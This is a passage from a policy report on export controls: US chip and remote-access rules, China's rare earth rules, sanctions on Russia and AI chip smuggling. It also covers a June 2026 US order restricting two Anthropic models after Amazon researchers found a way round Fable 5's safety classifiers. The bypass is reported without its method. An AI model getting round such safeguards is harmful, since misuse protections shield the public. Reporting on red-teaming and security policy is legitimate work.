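The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which Washington suspended as part of its truce with Beijing, would close this gap by extending the restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least 50%. A factory owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be restricted.

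The rule soon had consequences in Europe. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech, which was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions at the end of September 2025, citing concerns about how its chief executive was running it. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and European carmakers warned they might run out of parts.

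The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to impose, suspend and restore a rule of this kind without first asking for public comment. BIS did receive comments on the Affiliates Rule, and in its November 2026 notice it committed to considering them in later rulemaking. It may therefore revise the rule before applying it again.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

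Until November 2026, none of these methods stopped a Chinese company from renting American chips. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train an AI model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

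BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so the agency applies it first and takes comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. It is already law, although some press reports called it a proposal. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is very unusual for an export control rule. The rule uses "super intelligence" semiconductors to mean ordinary AI chips, because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

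Under the rule's main provision, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and Sudan. The data centre can be anywhere, and a customer in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China. BIS decides on applications case by case.

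A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that American rules also use for single chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore about 15,800 (2 × 495 × 16). BIS seems to have used 15,825 in its own planning, because the company quotas in its AI Diffusion Rule are exact multiples of that number. The threshold works out as follows:

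12,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer of them reach the threshold. A chip four times as powerful would reach it at about 190.

This is a low threshold for a rule meant to stop the training of advanced models. In January 2025 BIS estimated that a computing cluster one generation behind the leading ones needed 40,000 H100-class chips, and 760 chips is less than 2% of that. But companies also need chips to run trained models, and a few hundred can serve many users. BIS wanted to restrict both uses. It exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Without that exemption, the rule would have covered many ordinary Chinese businesses.

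The rule attaches a condition that follows the chips, although renting them out is still not legally an export. If a data centre buys chips for French customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Splitting the chips between sites may not help, because BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network. Under that approach, 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore exceed the threshold. Putting the chips inside foreign-made servers doesn't help either, because the rule has no de minimis limit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

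Data centres already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements, which could matter to operators that relied on BIS's advice that renting was not an export.

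### Five more countries that need licences

The second part of the November rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to end up elsewhere, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

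Both parts can apply to the same purchase. A Malaysian company that wants to buy 2,000 H100s and rent half of them to a Chinese AI developer needs permission both because it is in Malaysia and because of its customer. A French company with the same plan needs permission only because of its customer. An American cloud company building in Malaysia is exempt from the country requirement but not from the data centre requirement.

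The rule also affects chip designers. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise or the designer has American approval. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers based in countries subject to a licence requirement. A Singaporean start-up may therefore find it harder to have an ordinary processor made in Taiwan, even though neither the start-up nor the factory is American.

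The new list followed reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of passing on more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested and found server racks missing their chips.

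The governments concerned responded mildly. Singapore, which was on the list despite being a founder of Pax Silica, defended its reputation and asked Washington for details. Indonesia sought its industry's views, and a Thai vice minister promised closer checks on data centres. All three governments have reason to be careful because BIS has threatened import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in its export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

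The November rule fits poorly with Washington's other policy towards China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. For those chips, a Chinese company now faces the same standard of review whether it buys them or rents a large number abroad. BIS presents this sort of alignment as the November rule's purpose, but it also makes the rule's effect depend heavily on how many licences Washington grants.

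### The AI Diffusion Rule and its tiers

The November rule also repealed most of the Biden administration's chip quota rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The Trump administration had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally import advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on or use them to help outsiders train the most advanced models. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an arms embargo, for which BIS would presume that licence applications should be refused. Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of processing performance,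 or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by giving Washington security assurances.

Companies in the middle tier had two ways around the quota. Each customer could receive up to 26,900,000 units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A data centre company that accepted strict security conditions could receive far more, rising from 40,000 chips in each country in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

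This system would have controlled where computing power could be located worldwide, including in allied countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, so France and Germany could have bought freely while Poland, Portugal and Greece could not. Even companies with a worldwide authorisation could have placed no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the top tier.

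Under the November rule, most of the middle tier needs no licence unless the chips will serve Chinese or other restricted customers. The rule places much lighter demands on friendly governments but relies more on sellers and data centres to find out who their customers are. The old quotas limited what a dishonest buyer could obtain even if nobody discovered the deception.

### China's versions

China now has counterparts to all four American methods. When it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, it warned that people from any country who passed Chinese-origin goods on to American buyers would be legally liable. New dual-use regulations that took effect the same month let the commerce ministry control goods made outside China.

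The ministry used this power in October 2025. Under its rare earth rule, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product made outside China if listed Chinese materials accounted for at least 0.1% of its value. The $100 German instrument would have needed a licence if its magnet contained ten cents' worth of these materials, whereas American law covers its sale to China only if it contains more than $25 of controlled content. The licence requirement also covered rare earth products that foreign companies made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology. The ministry said it would generally refuse applications involving foreign armed forces, companies on its control lists, and firms in which those companies owned at least half.

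The rule on foreign-made products was due to apply from 1 December 2025, but China suspended it in November, so it has never applied. The latest extension of the suspension covers six notices from 2025, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). The notices control some battery and graphite products as well as rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China still requires a licence for seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets. Both outlets are small, but their accounts agree with the official dates.

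China has also partly suspended its lists of named companies. Besides the pause for 16 American entities under the truce, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports a suspension for 11 entities that China had barred from trading with or investing in the country. Chinese companies still have to apply before dealing with them. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force.

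| Rule | What it reaches | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US de minimis rule | Foreign products with enough controlled US content | In force |
| US foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Chips made abroad with US technology or equipment | In force worldwide |
| US data centre rule | Chips used to serve Chinese and other restricted companies | In force since 19 November |
| US licence requirement for five countries | AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force since 19 November |
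| US AI Diffusion Rule | AI chips and model weights worldwide | Never enforced; mostly repealed |
| US Affiliates Rule | Companies at least half owned by listed ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare earth rule | Foreign products made with Chinese materials or technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### Reach without consent

The case for these rules is that they avoid the failures of the alternatives. No other country can veto them, and they take effect quickly. The data centre rule came into force three days after BIS released it, while a Wassenaar proposal needs at least a year. They also deal with undercutting, which matching lists leave unsolved. If Japan and the United States refuse a sale and a supplier in a third country wants to make it, the foreign direct product rule may require that supplier to apply for an American licence.

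These rules can also encourage cooperation. The 2024 exemption for Japan and the Netherlands gave other supplier countries a reason to write similar controls. However, a government that adopts a control to avoid an American one may not agree with the reasons for it, and may grant licences more readily than Washington would like.

Allies have resisted such pressure before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to honour their contracts, and Washington lifted the controls that November. These allies belonged to CoCom and agreed that the Soviet Union was an adversary, but they objected to Washington deciding for them. The Dutch object to the MATCH Act for much the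 same reason.

Applying its own law abroad has also made it harder for the United States to argue that similar foreign rules are illegitimate. China announced its rare earth rule ten days after the Affiliates Rule, with the same 50% ownership test and a much lower content limit. Retaliation does not fully explain the rule, since China had prepared the legal powers the year before. If both countries applied their rules fully, a South Korean chipmaker could need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer and a Chinese licence to supply an American arms manufacturer.

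Using export controls in this rivalry could also damage the older regimes' legitimacy, a risk that officials and experts discussed at a SIPRI workshop in Canberra in September 2026. Governments outside the regimes may find it harder to see controls as a common defence against dangerous weapons if the largest powers also use them to gain an advantage over each other.

Extraterritorial rules also give companies a reason to remove the parts that trigger them. The German company needed to replace only $10 of American content to exempt its sales to China from the 25% rule. After the United States put satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Alcatel designed one without the restricted American parts, so China could launch it without American permission. American suppliers lost that business, and Chinese rockets still launched the satellites. Congress let the government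 relax the controls in 2013.

The foreign direct product rule is harder to escape, because a chipmaker would have to replace its American machines and design software as well as the parts in its products. That can take many years, which is why the rule worked so quickly against Huawei. But the rule also gives every company that sells to China a reason to prefer non-American equipment when a good alternative appears. The data centre rule creates the same incentive, and companies can act on it sooner. An operator in Malaysia can keep its Chinese customers without asking Washington for permission by installing Chinese chips to serve them, if it can buy enough.

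## The June 2026 US order restricting two AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are *hosted models*, meaning they run on computers that their American developer, Anthropic, controls or rents. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers but never get a copy of the model weights. The order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, and no other government could veto it. It cut off access for allied governments, American customers and some of Anthropic's own staff. The department withdrew it after eighteen days.

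### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

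Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

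American export rules do not count citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic would have needed a licence for almost everyone else, including foreign engineers in its American offices. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers that night.

After two weeks of talks, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government evidently worried less about approved organisations using Mythos 5 than about anyone being able to use Fable 5.

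The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter quoted in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news). Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and a share of its computing power.

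Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June the company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for Glasswing partners abroad.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, accepted a similar restriction without a public order. When it introduced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials their names. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the number at around 20 organisations. OpenAI said it planned a general release within weeks, and objected to this kind of government process becoming a "long-term default".

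### How a letter can impose a control

An *is-informed letter* is a US government letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named company, without public rulemaking. BIS normally uses one when it learns of a risky type of sale that its published rules do not cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about sales to particular Chinese customers. The letters are private, and public rules often follow them.

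The Anthropic letter used this familiar tool on an unusual scale. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

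The second ground fits the order poorly. A risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence could justify checks on some customers, but the order covered every foreign person from every country. The first ground has no such geographical limit, but it comes with procedural requirements. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process.

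Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters need not go through the process BIS uses for licence applications. That is normal practice for such letters, but it doesn't settle whether the Act's separate requirements for emerging technologies applied.

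### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export law traditionally covers things or information that pass from one person to another. People abroad can use a hosted model while the technology stays in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

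Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the government might be controlling the model's weights, its answers, or any use of it. The weights fit export law best, because whoever has them has the technology. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. It could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

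Controlling a model's answers has some basis in the rules, because information alone can count as controlled technology. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for building controlled hacking software, the instructions might be an export. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help make.

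The government therefore seems to need the third and broadest theory, that letting someone use the model is an export. For users inside the United States, this theory depends on the deemed export rule, which applies only if someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national. The dispute is over whether letting someone use a model counts as a "release". A foreign engineer who studies a laser company's production drawings learns how to make the laser, but someone who asks Fable to correct a program learns almost nothing about how to make Fable.

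BIS's guidance supports the narrower reading. In 2016 it explained that briefly seeing an item, or having theoretical access to technology, is not necessarily a release. Its older advice on renting computing power also did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided the user didn't receive the technology or the source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS currently lacks this power.

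The government's best reply is to point to *distillation*, in which a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of copying capabilities from its models this way. If users can extract much of what makes a model valuable, using it is harder to distinguish from obtaining it.

Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed export rule leaves out finished programs even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. Distillation also requires a massive number of questions. It might justify restricting a customer that sends millions of them, but it is a weak reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from using Fable.

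Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available, but that defence fits poorly with the main objection to the order. If the public received only answers from the model, and never the model itself, it is hard to argue that the model was widely available.

Other legal routes might have been firmer. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law protects the free exchange of informational materials, which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use its temporary category for new technologies to publish a control with technical thresholds. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

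No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm in the case.

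### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government has never published its evidence. The fullest account of its case comes from public comments by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as described by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the order and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said this work was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

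Anthropic denied that the flaw was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the day of the order, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such methods, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

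Anthropic later tested older models on the problems in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones, including a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

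The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the flaw added little to what attackers could already do. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the flaw. The evidence also doesn't settle whether the company refused a reasonable request before 12 June. Anthropic produced a better classifier within about two weeks, so a fix was possible, though perhaps not in the time the government allowed.

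Many cybersecurity specialists thought the order would do more harm than the flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their fear that American companies would stop building tools that help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Attackers and defenders rely on the same skill, since a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Removing a model hurts defenders most if attackers can use another one that is just as good.

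Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains the disagreement as a choice between two tests. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something new, which would rarely justify a control. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too, and this could cover almost every advanced model. Hoefer finds a serious argument for the second test, because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

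That argument is much stronger for model weights than for a hosted model. A developer can't take back copied weights, but it can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Fable within hours. Users would still have kept any attack code or details of software flaws they had already obtained, and a competitor would have kept the answers it needed for distillation. Waiting therefore carried some irreversible risk, but less than it would have with a stolen or published model.

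The administration may have had other motives for the order. Semafor reports that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and the two were still in court. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the administration's concerns extended beyond Anthropic, although it treated OpenAI more gently.

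### Reactions abroad

The order applied to allied governments as well as adversaries. It covered Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. A country can earn licence-free access to American quantum computers by adopting equivalent controls, but the June order offered allies no such route. Only Anthropic could apply for licences, and the 26 June exemption was for American institutions.

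Dependence on decisions in Washington frustrated European officials and other allies, according to Semafor. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at that month's G7 summit in France. The meeting was inconclusive and did not cover the order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

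RUSI expects the episode to encourage governments to build their own models. The European Commission had recently announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, was planning a "fully sovereign" British model. Both must have been in preparation before the order, so the order could have strengthened the case for them but not caused them.

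Countries that can't afford to develop a leading model may turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Many of the most popular are Chinese, and Singapore's national AI programme already builds on one such family, Alibaba's Qwen. The US government can't switch off a model that a foreign government runs on its own computers. The order therefore gave foreign customers a reason to avoid American models, much as the de minimis rule gives manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts.

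### What became of the precedent

American officials have treated the letter as a tool they can use again. Asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that decline the voluntary government testing of new models set up by the executive order of 2 June. The threat of another letter makes that testing less voluntary in practice.

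Kessler also expected more rules on the release of advanced models, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The two companies most affected, Anthropic and OpenAI, were also pressing for a fixed review process to replace model-by-model decisions, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

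Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a weakness on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the weakness in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. The proposal is voluntary, and a low score wouldn't stop the government from sending another letter.

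The June letter treated remote use of a model as an export under existing law. BIS did not write that position into its next major export control rule on AI, in November 2026. It directed the rule at remote access to chips and servers, and none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns the use of a hosted model. The rule also does not call renting computing power an export, which is hard to reconcile with the June letter. BIS has not explained the difference, and developers still have no published threshold for when a hosted model needs a licence.

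## Whether the replacements keep technology from its targets

Matching lists, bilateral deals and extraterritorial rules all let governments act without Russia's consent. Whether they work depends on what a government wants from a control. It may want *delay*, so that the target gets the technology later; a *higher cost*, so that the target pays more or accepts lower quality; or *denial*, so that the target can't get a useful quantity at all. A control can also set a *visible norm*, a public standard about what responsible suppliers don't sell, which may influence governments and companies that nobody can compel.

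A control can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. If a Chinese company buys a smuggled chip at twice the normal price, the control has raised the company's cost but not denied it the chip. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the control, and before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A country at war wants more bearings and circuits than it did in peacetime, so its imports may hold steady even if they would have risen without the control.

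### The coalition against Russia

In 2022 the EU, the United States and ten other governments restricted exports to Russia through their own laws. The ten are Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute. Counting each EU member state, the coalition has 38 governments, though *G7 Issues New Export Control Guidance to Combat Russian Sanctions Evasion*, an article by the compliance data company Kharon, counts 39. Thirty-five of the 38 belong to Wassenaar.

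The EU, Japan, Britain and the United States drew up the coalition's Common High Priority List (Global Affairs Canada, 2024). The list identifies 50 types of goods in six tiers, from integrated circuits, bearings and optical parts to computer-controlled machine tools. Each entry is a customs code rather than a technical threshold, so an official can check it against the shipping papers without measuring anything. But a code also covers many ordinary products. SIPRI notes that the coalition's restrictions reached many components that no export control had covered before.

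Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records, company accounts and railway shipments to measure how coalition countries' bans affected Russia's imports. They compared the change in banned imports with the change in other imports, which they used to estimate what would have happened without the bans. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Banned imports fell by 55% relative to the others, and by the end of 2023 the gap had grown to almost 72%.

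Russia made up part of the loss by importing nearly 150% more of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Türkiye. Because Russian customs forms record both the country of shipment and the country of manufacture, the researchers could separate new suppliers from new routes. Almost all the increase came from rerouting, and about two thirds of it was goods made in countries that had banned their export to Russia. Total imports of the banned products still fell by 27%, so rerouting replaced only about half of what Russia had lost.

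Russian companies that had relied on these imports lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology about 20%. The loss was about as large in 2023 as in 2022, so the companies had not adapted within two years. The value of their government contracts fell by 31%, which suggests that the state did not rescue them.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, are more sceptical about the goods that matter most. They compared Russian import volumes in 2021 and 2023 for 4,646 products. Other suppliers fully replaced the coalition's deliveries for 37% of the sanctioned products and for 73% of those on the priority list. The EU's share of the restricted goods fell from 76% to 17%, while China's rose from 25% to 63%. On this account, the sanctions mainly made imports more expensive. Prices of priority goods rose by 122%, and they attribute Russia's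 higher import prices mostly to sellers taking larger profits.

The two studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Emlinger and Lefebvre compare Russia's purchases with those of 2021. Egorov and colleagues compare them with what Russia would have bought without the bans, which is the better test of a control, though a Ukrainian commander might care more about the first comparison. Russia also tries hardest to replace the priority goods, while Egorov and colleagues' 27% is an average over thousands of products.

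Later figures look better for the coalition. KSE Institute (2024) put Russia's imports of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 at $8.77 billion, only 10% below the level before sanctions. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of these imports has since fallen by more than half for an extended period. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the newer estimate relies on what its trading partners report. Sellers who fear sanctions have reason to hide their sales, and the data are missing for the United Arab Emirates and incomplete for Hong Kong. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

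### Prices and routes

Trade can also rise in value while falling in quantity. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13%. The average price therefore roughly doubled. The article also cites Bank of Finland research, which found that Chinese prices to Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% over the same period. Press accounts compare this with a 9% rise, but they disagree about which prices rose by 9%. The Moscow Times says it was prices for similar goods shipped to other countries, while Fortune (2025) says it was prices for sanctioned goods exported by countries other than China.

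By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for priority goods, a premium of about 300%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. Russia was already paying more than those customers in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities. Across all suppliers, its premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. The higher cost is therefore well established for Chinese goods but much less so for Russia's imports as a whole.

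Machine tools, which Russia needs to make weapons, are the only tier of the priority list whose imports have grown since the controls began. Russia used to buy them mostly from coalition countries. It now depends on China and pays a premium of around 300%, so the coalition has made the machines more expensive for Russia but hasn't cut off its supply.

Russia still seems to get some of the coalition's own electronics. Hong Kong, rather than mainland China, replaced the coalition as the supplier of processors, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that much of this trade is in coalition-made chips. Ukrainian authorities regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

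The German economic research institute ifo estimates that 36% of the European military goods reaching Russia pass through Türkiye, 23% through China, 16% through Hong Kong and 10% through the Emirates (De La Feld, 2026, *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*). Until January 2024 these indirect exports were between 13% and 24% of the pre-war average. They have since fallen to 6%, after the EU widened its ban and pursued evasion harder. Enforcement against a few transit countries can evidently reduce the flow considerably, but the remaining 6% may be enough for a drone factory that needs only a few cheap parts for each aircraft.

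It is less clear which enforcement tools work. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) uses a three-country trade model in which loopholes weaken the controls, but Russia imports less critical technology when foreign companies that help it face sanctions. However, when Washington threatened foreign banks with such sanctions in December 2023, Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid China. The threat could still have reduced the quantities Russia bought, which their price measure would not capture.

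The countries that imposed the controls also lost some trade. More than 2,000 Finnish companies exported to Russia in 2019, compared with about 100 at the end of 2023. Simola, in *The collapse of trade with Russia has had a limited effect*, finds little damage to most sectors or to the Finnish economy as a whole, although Russian inputs became more expensive. Finland is an informative case because it borders Russia and had unusually close trade with it, but the war and other sanctions also contributed to the collapse.

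### Would a regime have done better against Russia?

Wassenaar could not have done this, because Russia would have had a vote on the priority list. The coalition also brought in Taiwan, a major chip supplier that Wassenaar has never admitted.

China's absence hurts the coalition most. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, calculate that China supplies close to 60% of Russia's imports. A regime would not have solved this either, because China is outside Wassenaar and would hardly have supported a ban on its own sales. Türkiye, a member since 1996, is a better test of what wide membership is worth. Membership did not make Ankara share its partners' view of Russia, and Türkiye is the main route by which European military goods get there.

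The effect on norms is hard to judge. China has stopped short of open arms transfers, which may reflect respect for a norm, but fear of losing European customers would explain it equally well. Simola (2026) concludes in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions have raised Russia's costs but can't substitute for support to Ukraine. The evidence supports claims that the replacements cause delay and raise costs, but not much more.

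### How many chips reach China

The controls on AI chips for China cover a much narrower range of products. American companies design most of the best chips and a few foreign factories make them, so Washington could restrict almost the whole supply without a regime. The main way around the controls is smuggling.

Nobody records smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer the number. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines two estimates. The first began with publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which involve chips with the computing power of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. The researchers reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then raised it to about 530,000 on the assumption that investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of grey-market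 sellers in China by their likely sales and added an allowance for deals that bypass those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

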